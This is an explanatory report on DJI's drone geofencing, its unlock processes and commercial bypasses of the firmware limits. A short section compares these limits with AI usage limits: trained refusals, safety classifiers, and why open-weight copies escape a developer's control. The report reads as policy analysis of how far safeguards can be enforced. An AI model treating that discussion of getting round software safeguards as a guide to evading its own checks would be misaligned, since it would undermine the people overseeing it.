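# DJI's drone geofencing, the unlocks that followed, and what they suggest for software limits on AI use

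## What is manufacturer-enforced geofencing, and why did DJI adopt it?

A geofence is a boundary that exists only in software. A device checks its position against the boundary and behaves differently on either side of it. A drone gets its position from GPS, and its firmware, the software that controls its hardware, does the check. According to *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015), the drone compares its location with a map of no-fly zones, warns the pilot through a phone app when a zone is close, and will not enter it.

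Geofencing is manufacturer-enforced when the company that makes the device, rather than a public authority, chooses the zones and writes the code that applies them. A pilot can break a law against flying near an airport and face the penalty afterwards, but a geofence prevents the flight, even if the pilot has never heard of the law or has permission to be there.

The best-known case is DJI, a company in Shenzhen, China, that makes most of the world's consumer drones. In 2013 it began using software to keep its drones away from airports and other sensitive places. It replaced the blocks with warnings in parts of Europe starting in 2024 and in the United States in January 2025.

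In the United States, air traffic controllers direct aircraft and keep them apart in controlled airspace, but not in uncontrolled airspace. Controlled airspace lies around some airports and at certain altitudes, according to *Airspace 101* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and drone pilots need permission to enter it. Most get that permission through the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC). A pilot applies in an app, software checks the request against official airspace data, and approval can arrive almost immediately. The FAA's *UAS Data Exchange (LAANC)* lists 726 airports where pilots can use the system for flights at or below 400 feet. A temporary flight restriction is a short-term official ban on flying in an area. The FAA's *Temporary Flight Restrictions (TFRs)* lists wildfires, hurricanes and certain major sporting events among the reasons for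 one.

Remote ID is a signal that identifies a drone in flight, like a number plate on a car. The US rule requiring it took full effect only in March 2024. Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect* lists an ID number, location and altitude among the contents of the broadcast. Neither LAANC nor Remote ID existed when DJI drew its first zones, so pilots had no near-instant way to get permission and the police had no standard signal for identifying a drone overhead.

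### The first no-fly zones

In late 2012, DJI launched the Phantom, a small drone that a beginner could fly more or less out of the box. Gary Mortimer, editor of the trade site sUAS News, estimated early sales at 8,000 a month. His estimate appears in UAS Vision's *DJI Programmes Phantom with No-Fly Zones Around 350 Airports*, an Australian news report from April 2014 that is also the fullest early account of DJI's no-fly zones.

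By that account, DJI first field-tested geofencing in Beijing in 2013, preventing all Phantoms from flying within 15 kilometres of Tiananmen Square. The first known use of the technology was therefore around a site of political protest rather than an airport. Hobbyists accused the company of bowing to censorship, and Mortimer said it had acted "because they were told to" by the Chinese authorities. DJI said that safety was its only motive. Mortimer offered no document to support his claim, and governments often restrict flights over the centres of capitals anyway, as the United States does in Washington.

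DJI added airports in April 2014, with a firmware release that blocked Phantom 2 series drones from flying near about 350 of them worldwide. AMA's *DJI adds “No Fly Zones” to its Phantom 2 quadrotor* (2014) reproduced DJI's statement that the release was meant to "prevent accidental flights in restricted areas". The restrictions applied only if owners installed the release, and DJI (2014) disclaimed liability for any injury that followed from an owner's "refusal to update".

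DJI had not spoken to Australia's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, before the zones became public. The regulator's spokesman, Peter Gibson, pointed out that DJI's list included only 10 of Australia's 400 or 500 aerodromes. He worried that pilots would reason that "if it is letting me do it, it must be OK". That worry has no easy fix, since a map that blocks only some forbidden places will always leave the impression that the rest are open. Even where the zones applied, they did not match the law. Australia required drones to stay 5.5 kilometres from an airfield, while DJI forbade take-off only within 2.4 kilometres and limited height beyond that, so a Phantom owner could obey every limit in the firmware and still fly illegally.

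### The White House crash

Early on Monday 26 January 2015, a DJI Phantom drone crashed on the South Lawn of the White House. The man flying it worked for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which said the flight had nothing to do with his job. By the next day, President Obama was calling for drone regulation (Geier, 2015, *Obama calls for drone regulation after White House crash*).

DJI responded within days by announcing what it called a mandatory firmware update, which would prevent Phantom 2 drones from taking off or flying within 25 kilometres of downtown Washington. In its release, published by sUAS News as *DJI Announces Mandatory Firmware Update* (2015), DJI said the restriction would help users comply with an FAA notice that already limited unmanned flight around the capital. DJI also promised to extend the no-fly zones to more than 10,000 airports. A DJI spokesman, Michael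 Perry, told the Associated Press in *Drone maker plans software to block Washington flights* (2015) that the firmware already covered about 700 airports, and that DJI had planned the Washington update before the crash and only moved up its release.

DJI may have released the update too soon. It withdrew the update before the end of February after reports of what The Verge Today's *Unexpected issues force drone maker DJI to roll back ‘White House’ update* called "unanticipated flight behavior". Siegel (2015), in *DJI rolls back buggy update that restricted D.C. flights following White House crash*, asked whether fear of liability had also played a part, but had no evidence that it did. A year earlier, Mortimer had complained that the Tiananmen zone caused "fly-aways", where the operator loses control of the drone. The same firmware applies the geofence and keeps the aircraft in the air, so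 a mistake in the geofencing can disrupt the flight.

### The push for a legal requirement

In Congress, the crash became an argument for requiring every manufacturer to do what DJI had done. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California introduced the Consumer Drone Safety Act on 18 June 2015, with Senator Charles Schumer of New York. The FAA had sent her more than 190 incident reports for March to November 2014, about 25 of which described near-collisions with crewed aircraft. In her speech (Feinstein, 2015, *Congressional Record Volume 161, Number 98*), she praised DJI's Washington update as voluntary and "commonsense" but did not mention that DJI had withdrawn it in February. Her main point was that the FAA had no legal authority to make other manufacturers follow suit. The bill would have let the agency set safety requirements for consumer drones, possibly including geofencing and safeguards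 against tampering. It would also have required manufacturers to update drones they had already sold, where feasible.

Over the summer pilots repeatedly reported drones near New York's airports. CBS News' *Schumer Wants New Drone Technology As Airport Sightings Grow* cited FAA figures showing that pilots' unconfirmed sightings had risen from 238 in all of 2014 to more than 650 by 9 August 2015. In September Schumer said he would offer a blunter measure, an amendment to the FAA's funding bill. It would require geofencing on any drone sold or operated in the United States to keep it from operating within two miles of an airport or above 500 feet, according to Balsamo (2015), in *Schumer wants to keep drones way from airports, major events*. By mid-November the proposal had "stalled", Leswing wrote, but this might not matter because the industry seemed ready to deal with the problem itself.

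### GEO

DJI's announcement of 17 November 2015 prompted that remark. DJI (2015) introduced a new system called Geospatial Environment Online, or GEO, with airspace data from AirMap, a California company that gathers such data from aviation authorities. GEO added prisons and power plants to the map. It also let pilots with a verified DJI account unlock some of the zones, though not Washington. For the first time, the map could change from day to day, because AirMap would pass on temporary flight restrictions and DJI would send them to the pilot's app. These updates required an internet connection, and DJI acknowledged that it was still working on a solution for customers who flew without one.

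DJI (2015) opened a public test version of the system in North America and Europe on 31 December. The finished system was added to the company's main flight app in July 2016. The release *DJI GO App Now Includes GEO Geofencing System* (RoboticsTomorrow, 2016) said it then covered 17 countries with 860 million people, and highlighted temporary restrictions around wildfires. California's fire service had grown more concerned about unsafe drone flying. Feinstein's speech included the service's account of a firefighting helicopter that had to brake in mid-air because a hobbyist's drone was ten feet ahead.

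DJI introduced its No Fly Zone system in 2013 and GEO in 2016. The older system had no live updates and no self-unlocking. *DJI Refines Geofencing To Enhance Airport Safety, Clarify Restrictions*, a company release carried by EDACafe, gives this sequence correctly, but a later DJI statement (2025) says the company "first introduced the GEO system in 2013".

### Why DJI moved first, and why it mattered

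DJI said in 2025 that it adopted geofencing because consumer drones were new in 2013, formal rules were sparse, and it wanted to keep customers from accidentally flying into restricted airspace. This is partly right. Some places did have rules for pilots, such as the Australian distance limit and the Washington notice, but there was no American rule for manufacturers. There was also no reason to think that someone who had just bought a Phantom in a camera shop knew the rules for pilots. A block in the firmware could keep that buyer out of restricted airspace even if they had never seen a notice to aviators.

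By 2015 DJI also had a political reason. Kevin Pomfret, a lawyer who worked on drones, told Leswing that the industry was responding to calls for action from federal and state agencies, to "maybe hold off on draconian legislation". DJI said that GEO had been in development "since the summer", when Feinstein and Schumer made their proposals. That timing is consistent with Pomfret's explanation but does not prove it. The proposals came too late to explain the zones of 2013 and 2014.

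DJI openly opposed a mandate. When it announced GEO, the company argued that it had met operators with permission to fly in virtually every area that might seem a good place for a geofence, and that such permission could vary by date and time. A law that blocked drones by location alone would shut those operators out. Brendan Schulman, the DJI vice president who led the work on GEO, called strict geofencing "the wrong approach" in most instances. The argument is a good one, and it also served DJI's commercial interests. Leswing reported that 71% of US government approvals for commercial drone use involved DJI hardware, so the pilots a rigid law would have grounded were often DJI's customers.

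The same dominance made DJI's private decision matter almost as much as a public rule. Drone Industry Insights' *Drone market shares USA after China USA disputes* found that DJI had made 76.1% of the drones in a US registration database in 2020. DroneXL's *2020 drone industry trends outlined in new DroneAnalyst report* (2020) gave a lower figure from a survey, about 68% of the North American market, down from 79% in 2018. The registry reflects a decline more slowly because it still counts old aircraft, including those of firms that have stopped making drones. Counting them is useful for estimating a geofence's reach, since old aircraft still fly. On either figure, a restriction DJI set applied to roughly seven in ten American drones, provided their owners had installed the firmware.

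DJI's geofence did not apply to other manufacturers' drones. 3D Robotics, an American rival, announced a geofence the same week DJI announced GEO, but smaller firms had yet to put one fully in place, and hobbyists could build a drone without one. Reece Clothier, an aerospace engineer at the Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology, said in 2014 that his students could build such a drone in two days.

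### Usage limits on AI

Companies that develop AI models also set usage limits, which are rules about who may use an AI system, where, or for what. A company might turn away customers in certain countries, for example, or forbid anyone to use its model to develop a biological weapon. Companies enforce some of these rules in software and state others only in their terms of service. How much a company can enforce depends a good deal on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so every request passes through machines the provider controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and run it on their own machines. The developer does not see what people ask of those copies and cannot recall them.

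Software limits on AI use include trained refusals and safety classifiers. A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. It is stored in the model's parameters, so anyone who copies the parameters also copies the refusal. A safety classifier is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. If someone asks a hosted model how to make a nerve agent, the model may refuse, or a classifier may block the request before the model answers. The provider decides whether to run a classifier on a hosted model, but anyone running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model makes that decision themselves.

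## How did DJI's system decide where a drone could fly?

DJI's system relied on a stored list of zones, with the location, shape and category of each. When satellite positioning placed the drone in or near a zone, the response depended on the zone's category. The drone could fly on while a message appeared on the pilot's phone, stay below a certain height, stop in mid-air, or fail to start.

### From a satellite fix to a blocked take-off

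The comparison is simple geometry, and *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) describes the usual tests. A drone is inside a circular zone if its distance from the centre is less than the radius. For a polygon, the software draws a line outward from the drone and counts how many of the zone's edges the line crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. The circle test takes less computing, but circles fit most real sites badly. A circle big enough to cover a long runway also covers a lot of ground on either side, where aircraft seldom fly low.

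The zone data reached the drone through the pilot's phone or tablet. In a tutorial for outside developers, DJI describes an app that fetches all the zones within 20 kilometres of the aircraft and fetches them again as the aircraft moves. In another DJI developer reference, the app imports the data for an area and then copies it to the aircraft. Pilots could not avoid the check by using another company's app. *No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas*, from the mapping software company DroneDeploy, explains that DroneDeploy's own app restricts nothing, but that the DJI software underneath it prevents take-off in a zone DJI has blocked.

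DJI's *Inspire 2 Series User Manual* (2018), for a professional camera drone, describes what the pilot would see. If the drone was on the ground inside a blocked zone, its motors would not start. If it was in the air and approached the edge of a Restricted Zone, it slowed down and hovered. If it took off with a poor satellite signal and the system only later detected that it was inside a blocked zone, the app began a 20-second countdown, and then the drone landed. The pilot could still steer during the descent, though not climb, and DJI advised using that time to reach a safe landing spot. Vagal and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the operator "loses control" after the countdown.

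DJI later lengthened the countdown and added a buffer around each blocked zone. In the manual for the Matrice 4, a drone for professional users, the countdown is 100 seconds and the buffer is about 20 metres wide (DJI, 2025). A drone that takes off inside the buffer can rise, land or fly away from the zone, but cannot fly towards it.

### What each zone type demanded

GEO had four main zone types. The examples below are from the United States.

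| Zone type | What the pilot had to do | What the drone did | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning Zone | Read a notice | Flew normally | Controlled airspace; some heliports |
| Enhanced Warning Zone | Acknowledge a warning | Flew normally once the pilot had done so | Wildlife protection areas |
| Authorization Zone | Unlock the zone with a verified DJI account | Would not start its motors without an unlock | Most temporary flight restrictions; the area 15 to 30 miles from central Washington |
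| Restricted Zone | Get DJI's approval | Would not start its motors, and hovered if it reached the edge from outside | The centres of busy airports; the area within 15 miles of central Washington |

Most of the examples come from DJI's *Airport GEO Zones*, an explainer for customers. The example about temporary restrictions comes from the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wrote on a 2017 collision. The NTSB investigates aviation accidents in the United States. DJI's 2018 manual also lists Altitude Zones, where a drone could fly only up to a set height.

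The categories were less tidy in practice. DJI's explainer reserved Enhanced Warning Zones for concerns that were "not primarily safety-related", but Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues mapped DJI's zones over Tampa, Florida, in April 2018 and found Enhanced Warning Zones around two airports (*Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, 2019). The map colours also changed. In DJI's developer tutorial, yellow marked an Authorization Zone, which was locked, but in the 2025 manual it marks a Warning Zone.

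### The shape of an airport zone in 2017 and 2018

Near an airport, the limit depended on a drone's height as well as its location. Wallace and colleagues describe an inner circle where a drone could neither take off nor fly, with a radius that depended on the airport's size and shape. In a one-mile-wide ring around that circle, the drone could fly below a ceiling that started 20 metres above the ground at the inner edge and rose outward at 15 degrees. Crewed aircraft descend towards a runway and climb away from it, so a drone needs to stay lower the closer it is to the airport.

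For a drone *d* metres beyond the inner edge, the ceiling in metres was

20 + *d* × tan 15°

At 15 degrees, the ceiling rose about 0.268 metres for every metre outward. By 500 metres beyond the inner edge it had risen 134 metres, to about 154 metres (505 feet). US rules generally limit small drones to 400 feet (about 122 metres). The ceiling passed that height 380 metres from the inner edge, so across most of the ring a drone could stay under DJI's ceiling and still be above the US limit.

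DJI's *Inspire 2 User Manual* (2017) supports this outline, and DJI's *Phantom 4 Pro / Pro+ Series User Manual* (2018) gives the same figures for a cheaper drone. But the manuals describe the slope as "starting at 65 feet (20 meters) from the edge of airport", which could mean a height or a horizontal distance. Wallace and colleagues took it as a height. If it were a distance, with the slope rising from the ground at that point, the ceiling in the worked case would be about 129 metres. The height reading is more plausible, because under the distance reading a drone could hardly leave the ground in a strip at the inner edge.

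The figures for the outer edge also differ slightly. One mile out, the formula gives a ceiling of about 451 metres, while the manuals give 500 metres, the greatest height DJI allowed these drones anywhere. Either the ceiling jumped by about 49 metres there or one of the printed figures is approximate.

Wallace and colleagues give the distance at which a pilot received a warning as 0.062 miles (100 metres) for airports but 0.062 miles (500 metres) for other restricted sites. The 500 is a slip, since 0.062 miles is almost exactly 100 metres and the manuals give 100 metres in both cases. The other sites had no sloping ceiling, only a circle where the drone could not take off.

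### From circles to bow ties

In the United States, GEO also drew a much larger circle around each airport, five miles in radius. Most of it was only a Warning Zone, with smaller blocked zones nearer the centre of busy airports. The distance came from federal law and FAA guidance, under which hobbyists were expected to contact the airport before flying within five miles of it. Adam Lisberg, a DJI spokesman, later said in Bloomberg Government's *Gatwick-Style Drone Chaos Could Happen Here, Absent FAA Clarity* that the number "was just sort of slapped in there" while the FAA was still working out how to deal with drones. The circle covers about 200 square kilometres and is the same whichever way the runways point.

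DJI announced a replacement, GEO 2.0, in October 2018. The release, reproduced in DroneDJ's *DJI introduces 3D-like geofencing solution, GEO 2.0* (2018), describes a zone shaped like a bow tie. The strongest restrictions covered a rectangle 1.2 kilometres wide around each runway and the flight paths at either end. Looser restrictions covered an oval reaching 6 kilometres from the runway. Drones could fly in more of the space beside the runways, and at low altitude more than 3 kilometres beyond the runway's end, where an approaching aircraft is still fairly high. DJI sorted airports into high, medium and low risk, mainly by traffic, and drew larger zones around the riskier ones. Around other sensitive sites, it could now draw polygons that followed the site's boundary.

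These shapes required better data, including the exact position of each runway. In North America, DJI replaced AirMap, its original supplier, with PrecisionHawk. It chose a third company, Altitude Angel, when it extended the system to 32 European countries in February 2019 (DJI, 2019).

DJI's explainer lists several older models, including the Phantom 3 series and the Inspire 1, that stayed on the original system rather than moving to GEO 2.0. Two DJI drones at the same spot near an airport could therefore have different limits.

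### What the check depended on

According to the 2018 manual, the Inspire 2 applied zones only when satellite positioning was available, because the check depended on the drone's location. Without positioning, only height limits remained. When the signal was weak, DJI set a strict limit of 30 metres, or 8 metres if the drone's downward-looking vision system was switched on.

The stored map also had to be current. Pilots received new permanent zones by updating the flight app and the drone's firmware. Some updates were optional, but DJI could make others mandatory, which kept more drones on the current map. Fortune (2017), reporting on a mandatory update for the small Spark drone, noted that DJI's products stopped working if owners did not install such updates, and that this risked upsetting customers.

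Temporary flight restrictions were harder to handle, because the pilot's phone or tablet had to go online while the restriction was in force. Many people fly in places with poor mobile coverage, and some of the most important restrictions are over wildfires, which are often far from any town.

The collision the NTSB investigated shows how this could fail. On the evening of 21 September 2017, a hobbyist in Brooklyn flew a DJI Phantom 4 about two and a half miles out over the water, well out of his sight. It struck a US Army Black Hawk helicopter about 300 feet up, which landed safely with minor damage. The FAA had banned drone flights in the area because the United Nations General Assembly was meeting in New York, but the hobbyist told investigators he did not know about temporary restrictions. He relied on "the app" to tell him whether he could fly, and it had given no warning.

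The app gave no warning. In August, a fault had prevented some users from unlocking certain temporary restrictions. After many complaints, DJI switched off the whole temporary-restriction feature so that authorised pilots, including some helping to fight fires, could keep working. It did not tell users, and did not restore the feature until October. Even if the feature had been on, the hobbyist's tablet had no mobile data, so he would have had to connect it to the internet at some point while the ban was active to get a warning. The NTSB attributed the collision to his flying beyond his line of sight, with his poor knowledge of the rules as a contributing factor. It did not blame DJI, whose app was meant only as advice. But the pilot had taken the lack of a warning as permission, which was the danger Peter Gibson had pointed to in 2014. DJI's decision to switch the feature off was defensible,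 since the fault was obstructing emergency work, but its decision to leave users assuming the feature was still on is much harder to defend.

Finally, the check depended on unaltered firmware. The code that enforced the zones ran on the owner's drone, and DJI had no one there to confirm that it was still the code DJI had written.

### DJI's map and the FAA's

Even with a good signal, an up-to-date database and intact firmware, a pilot could get the wrong idea of the law from a DJI drone, because DJI and the FAA drew their maps for different purposes. DJI based its later airport zones on Annex 14, the airport standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation. The relevant part defines imaginary surfaces around a runway that buildings and masts should not rise through, because they would endanger aircraft. The FAA's map of controlled airspace instead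 shows where a pilot needs permission to fly.

Annex 14 suited DJI because the company sold drones all over the world. DJI explained in its 2019 announcement that it could apply the same principles everywhere, including in countries that were still writing their drone rules. For the American version, DJI also drew on Part 77, the FAA's rules on obstructions near airports. But Part 77, like Annex 14, is about obstacles rather than permission to fly.

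DJI's software could block a flight that the FAA had permitted, or allow one for which the pilot needed permission and had none. It could allow such a flight because DJI treated controlled airspace in general as a Warning Zone. DJI's explainer justified this with an FAA notice from October 2015, under which hobbyists did not have to consider classes of airspace if they notified any airport within five miles. The rules later changed to require drone pilots to get permission before entering controlled airspace, so DJI's classification became misleading.

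DJI had also interpreted the law narrowly in deciding what counted as an airport. One section of a 2012 federal statute named heliports and seaplane bases, while the section on model aircraft mentioned only "an airport". DJI concluded that the model aircraft section probably did not cover heliports, so it did not make them Authorization Zones. That reading was reasonable, but a drone is just as dangerous to a helicopter whatever the wording. Wallace and colleagues found that DJI's zones around three heliports in downtown Tampa extended only a tenth of a mile and produced only a warning. The zones were not always centred on the helipads, so a drone could come close to a helicopter before the drone's pilot saw any message.

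In January 2025, DJI acknowledged that its Annex 14 zones "did not always align with official FAA data" and that the mismatch had confused pilots. It replaced its American zones with the FAA's data in the same update that turned the blocks into warnings. Pilots got the new map the same way they had got earlier ones, which according to DJI meant connecting the flight app to the internet and tapping "Update".

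## How could an authorised pilot get a zone unlocked?

A pilot with permission to fly in a zone that DJI blocked still needed an unlock from the company. A hobbyist could unlock an Authorization Zone on the spot with a mobile phone, but had to apply to DJI's staff to unlock a Restricted Zone. Police and fire departments could apply once and have the limits lifted for years.

### Unlocking a zone alone

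Under the rules DJI announced in November 2015, a pilot could unlock Authorization Zones for free after verifying an account with a credit card, debit card or mobile phone number. DJI did not ask for evidence that the pilot had permission to fly, and told customers they were responsible for making sure they did. A partner company handled the verification, and DJI promised not to collect or store the card and phone details. If an investigation compelled disclosure, the partner could tell the authorities which card or phone number was linked to an unlock at a particular place and time.

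DJI describes a later version of the process in a guide for professional users. When the pilot tried to start the motors, a notice appeared and the app asked for a phone number. DJI texted a code to the pilot, who entered it, confirmed that they were authorised to fly there and accepted responsibility for the flight. The zone stayed unlocked for 24 hours. Unlocking required an internet connection on almost every model.

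A pilot who falsely claimed to have permission could unlock a zone as easily as one who had it. This hardly mattered for DJI's main purpose, preventing accidental flights, because someone who has just entered a code and ticked a box knows that the airspace is sensitive. But the same minimal check covered most temporary flight restrictions and the outer ring around Washington, where a false declaration could do real damage.

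### Applying to DJI's staff

At first nobody could unlock a Restricted Zone. By July 2018 professional pilots could apply to do so through DJI's website. Pilots also had to apply to exceed the ceiling of an Altitude Zone, or to fly in an Authorization Zone without an internet connection.

According to DJI's guide, applicants first registered as an individual or an organisation and confirmed a phone number. They gave the drone's model, the serial number of its flight controller (the onboard computer that steers it) and each pilot's DJI account. They chose a whole zone or drew a smaller area on a map, then entered dates and a reason. Finally, they uploaded proof of permission, such as a flight permit or an agreement with an airport.

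DJI openly favoured organisations. It was more likely to approve their requests and gave them longer licences, especially if they supplied a letter on headed paper. An individual might hold the same FAA permission, so the preference reflected how much DJI trusted the applicant rather than what the law allowed.

If DJI approved the request, the pilot downloaded an unlocking licence to the drone through the flight app. The download needed an internet connection, but the flight did not. The licence worked only on the drone with the matching serial number. DJI's guide warns that confusing the letter O with a zero in that number could leave an approved pilot without a usable licence.

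VirginiaView's *Acquiring Authorization to Operate an sUAS* (2021), a guide for certified drone pilots, reports that its writer's most recent approval took about five minutes, but warns that some zones could take weeks of planning. Its worked example is the airport at Blacksburg, Virginia, which has no control tower and lies in uncontrolled airspace. A certified pilot could fly there below 400 feet without asking the FAA, but needed DJI's permission in the part of the area that DJI had made an Authorization Zone.

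Once a pilot's application succeeded, DJI knew who planned to fly, with which aircraft, where, when and why. Its terms for the unlock feature allowed it to disclose this information in order to cooperate with law enforcement or other government agencies (DJI, 2019). This was broader than its 2015 position, which referred to investigations that compelled disclosure. The terms also made the pilot solely responsible for the flight and let DJI block an unlocked place again without notice.

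Asking people to prove who they are also creates records that can leak. In September 2017 a security researcher told DJI that unauthorised users could reach data on one of its American servers. According to DJI's *Notice of Data Breach* (2017), the data included scans of photo identification that customers had uploaded, which could show their addresses, dates of birth and passport numbers. DJI did not say why customers had uploaded the scans, so the scans may have been unrelated to unlocking.

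### How long pilots waited

In July 2018 DJI (2018) announced that its review team now worked around the clock and processed most requests within 30 minutes, though unusual cases could take longer. DroneLife, a trade publication, welcomed the change and said that getting airspace unlocked in good time had "not always been easy for enterprise users". DJI's later guide gives a target of one hour for all reviewed requests. Because the 30-minute figure covered only most requests, the longer target does not show that reviews had slowed down.

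Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told The Verge in February 2025 that a person had to look at every application and that DJI did its best to respond within an hour (Hollister, *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*). He said the burden on the company had been "growing exponentially", even though it had added staff to cover day and night. He gave no figures for applications or reviewers, so it is hard to know how literally to take "exponentially".

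Welsh guessed, plausibly, that no regulator had made geofencing compulsory partly because the regulator would then have had to process all those requests itself. Whether or not he was right, the workload is a real problem, because the number of legitimate exceptions grows as more people find uses for drones.

### Two permissions for one flight

LAANC gives near-instant approval only up to the height that the FAA has mapped for each area, according to the FAA's *Chapter 12. National Programs*. An air traffic manager decides on requests to fly higher, but still below 400 feet. Only pilots flying under Part 107, the FAA's rules for commercial and other non-recreational drone use, can make these requests through LAANC.

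FAA approval did not itself unlock the drone, according to *Does LAANC unlock my DJI Geofence in a no-fly zone (NFZ)?*, a help page from Aloft, a company that provides LAANC to pilots. In a Restricted Zone, the pilot had to get the FAA's approval and then upload a copy to DJI as proof, so the pilot could not make both requests at once. Aloft said it was working on a way to combine them.

DJI conceded in January 2025 that pilots with instant approval from LAANC still had to apply to the company, wait for a manual review and obtain a licence. Welsh gave Hollister the example of a roofing survey. He estimated that about half of urban areas in the United States lie in controlled airspace, so surveying about half of all roofs by drone requires FAA permission. The flight is low and short, but the permission may cover only a set block of time, so the pilot could lose the job if DJI was slow.

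**Illustration, with invented times.** A surveyor receives LAANC approval at 1 p.m. to fly over a roof in a Restricted Zone until 3 p.m. She immediately sends the approval to DJI, which replies at 2 p.m., exactly on target. The share of her approved time that has gone is

1 hour ÷ 2 hours = 50%

If the survey takes 75 minutes, she can no longer finish it. Waiting 30 minutes for a reply would have used a quarter of her time, and waiting five minutes about 4%.

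Pilots who could plan ahead avoided most of this loss. Part 107 pilots could ask for LAANC approval up to 90 days in advance and send it to DJI well before the job. VirginiaView advised them to request an unlock lasting a few weeks, in case of bad weather. Welsh's estimate also includes airspace that DJI didn't block, since controlled airspace in general was only a Warning Zone. The wait mattered most for urgent flights in Restricted Zones, especially those by the emergency services.

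### The Qualified Entities Program

DJI set up the Qualified Entities Program so that public agencies would not need a new unlock for each mission. An early DJI leaflet, *Qualified Entities Program (QEP)*, announced a trial on three professional or high-end models. The program later covered nearly all DJI drones. An approved agency received a certificate that lifted the geofence throughout its own country for at least five years.

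DJI collected more information from these agencies than from ordinary applicants. DJI's *QEP Application Form* (2019) has spaces for the name, email address, mobile number and postal address of the person in charge of the agency's drones, and for the serial number of each flight controller. The agency also sent a letter on headed paper and a copy of the chief pilot's licence or an equivalent flight authorisation. *QEP* (Singh, 2021), a guide on DJI's website, gave expected approval times of 24 to 74 hours in the United States and Canada and ten working days in Europe. Twice a year, DJI asked its North American members to check that their details were still correct.

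The police department in Everett, Washington, joined DJI's Qualified Entity Program in November 2021 at no charge. Its agreement, *UAS/Drone Qualified Entity Program* (2021), also allowed private companies to join, although DJI's public guides mention only government and public safety bodies. A company had to submit written operating procedures detailed enough to satisfy DJI, including plans for training, maintenance, emergencies and flying near airports.

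The agreement also imposed conditions on the police. Pilots had to be at least 18 and adequately trained, and the department was responsible for them. It could not resell a drone without restoring the no-fly zones. If the department broke these terms, DJI could end its rights under the agreement immediately. DJI, a private manufacturer, was therefore setting conditions on how a police force used its own aircraft in airspace that the FAA regulates.

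DJI (2021) also promised in the agreement to remove altitude limits from professional drones. According to Singh, however, the program had a default ceiling of 500 metres, and an agency that needed to fly higher, for instance in the mountains, had to email DJI.

### Complaints from police and fire crews

Some agencies were pleased with the program. Singh quotes Rickard Henningsson of the Swedish Police Authority, who said that since joining the program his officers could fly "without restrictions". Singh was writing for DJI's website, where a complaint was unlikely to appear.

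Wayne Baker, DJI's director of public safety integration, told Hollister that police and fire agencies sometimes met blocked areas daily or weekly, and did not have time to present their permissions when, for example, an autistic child was missing in bad weather. He said the QEP had helped, but agencies still had trouble when pilots went to another area or changed logins.

Each certificate was tied to a DJI account, so if several people flew the same drone under different accounts, each had to download and enable their own certificate. Singh advised agencies to share a single account to avoid this. A repair could cause a similar problem, because a new flight controller usually had a new serial number, which the agency then had to report to DJI.

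The difficulty with flying in another area is harder to explain, since a QEP certificate covered the whole country. Some agencies may have used narrower unlocks. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a page on a Colorado government website, offers a template letter for asking DJI to lift its limits throughout "the State of Colorado". An unlock on those terms would not help a Colorado crew sent to a fire in Utah. Welsh described this kind of case, in which crews went to help a neighbouring agency in a disaster and spent "precious minutes or hours" getting their drones unlocked.

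During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, DJI tried to accommodate fire crews by using a zone that pilots could unlock themselves. Welsh argued that a stricter block could have hampered firefighters while doing little to stop sightseers, because many of them would never have connected to the internet to receive the restriction.

Hollister asked whether a slow unlock had ever led to a death, an injury or severe damage to property. Baker replied that DJI had no evidence that it had, though he thought one could "reasonably infer" that a delay might have reduced a victim's chances. Welsh also couldn't point to a specific death, and declined to discuss individual unlocks because of privacy concerns. DJI has added more than 1,000 entries since 2013 to its map of people reportedly saved with the help of drones. The map is good evidence that drones are useful in rescues, but it doesn't show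 whether anyone died while a crew waited for DJI to unlock a zone.

Harm of this kind would be hard to detect. If a search drone takes off 20 minutes late and the missing person is found dead, nobody can be sure that an earlier flight would have saved them. Still, DJI was defending its decision to remove the blocks and had good reason to cite a case if it knew of one. DJI's account of its process and the complaints it reported are good evidence of the delays, but the claim that the delays caused deaths is a guess.

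## Who removed the limits without DJI's permission, and how did DJI respond?

By 2017, pilots who could not get an unlock from DJI, or did not want to ask for one, could buy a way around the limits. The best-known seller was Coptersafe, a small online business in Russia. Its software and hardware modifications cost a few hundred dollars and let a DJI drone fly in no-fly zones and exceed DJI's limits on height and speed.

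### Coptersafe and its customers

A Coptersafe spokesman said in Vice's *Drone Pilots Are Buying Russian Software*, published in June 2017, that the business began because DJI's geofences had stopped his aerial video company from filming in places where the local authorities had allowed it to fly. He spoke well of DJI and thought geofencing important, but wanted the limits to follow local law.

In Reagan (2017), *Russian Drone Mod Jailbreaks DJI Safety Feature*, Coptersafe complained that DJI took too long to approve flights, even for pilots with all the right documents. It also said that firefighters, emergency services and police had asked for its products. The article doesn't name any of these agencies, and Coptersafe, which sold ways around a safety feature, had an interest in mentioning respectable customers. The claim is still believable, because DJI itself later said that police and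 fire crews kept encountering blocked areas.

Coptersafe's advertising appealed to other customers too. IBTimes UK described a promotional video in which a Mavic drone climbed above 2,000 feet, well over DJI's own ceiling and five times the usual American limit. Few authorised pilots would need to fly that high. Coptersafe did tell customers on its website to obey local law and that they flew at their own risk.

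Reagan gave a price of around $350, while SiliconANGLE's *DJI updates drone software to prevent flight restriction hacking* (2017) put the average at about $200. They may have looked at different products. Some pilots doubted that the products worked, and members of online forums tried to pool money to test one. Kevin Finisterre, a security consultant and longtime critic of DJI, had ordered from the site and told Vice that it was genuine.

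By early July, hackers had worked out how Coptersafe's software operated and released free versions, according to a Neowin report that SiliconANGLE cited. Owners no longer needed to spend $200 or trust an unknown website, so the price can't have held many people back after that. Finisterre also put a modified drone up for sale on eBay.

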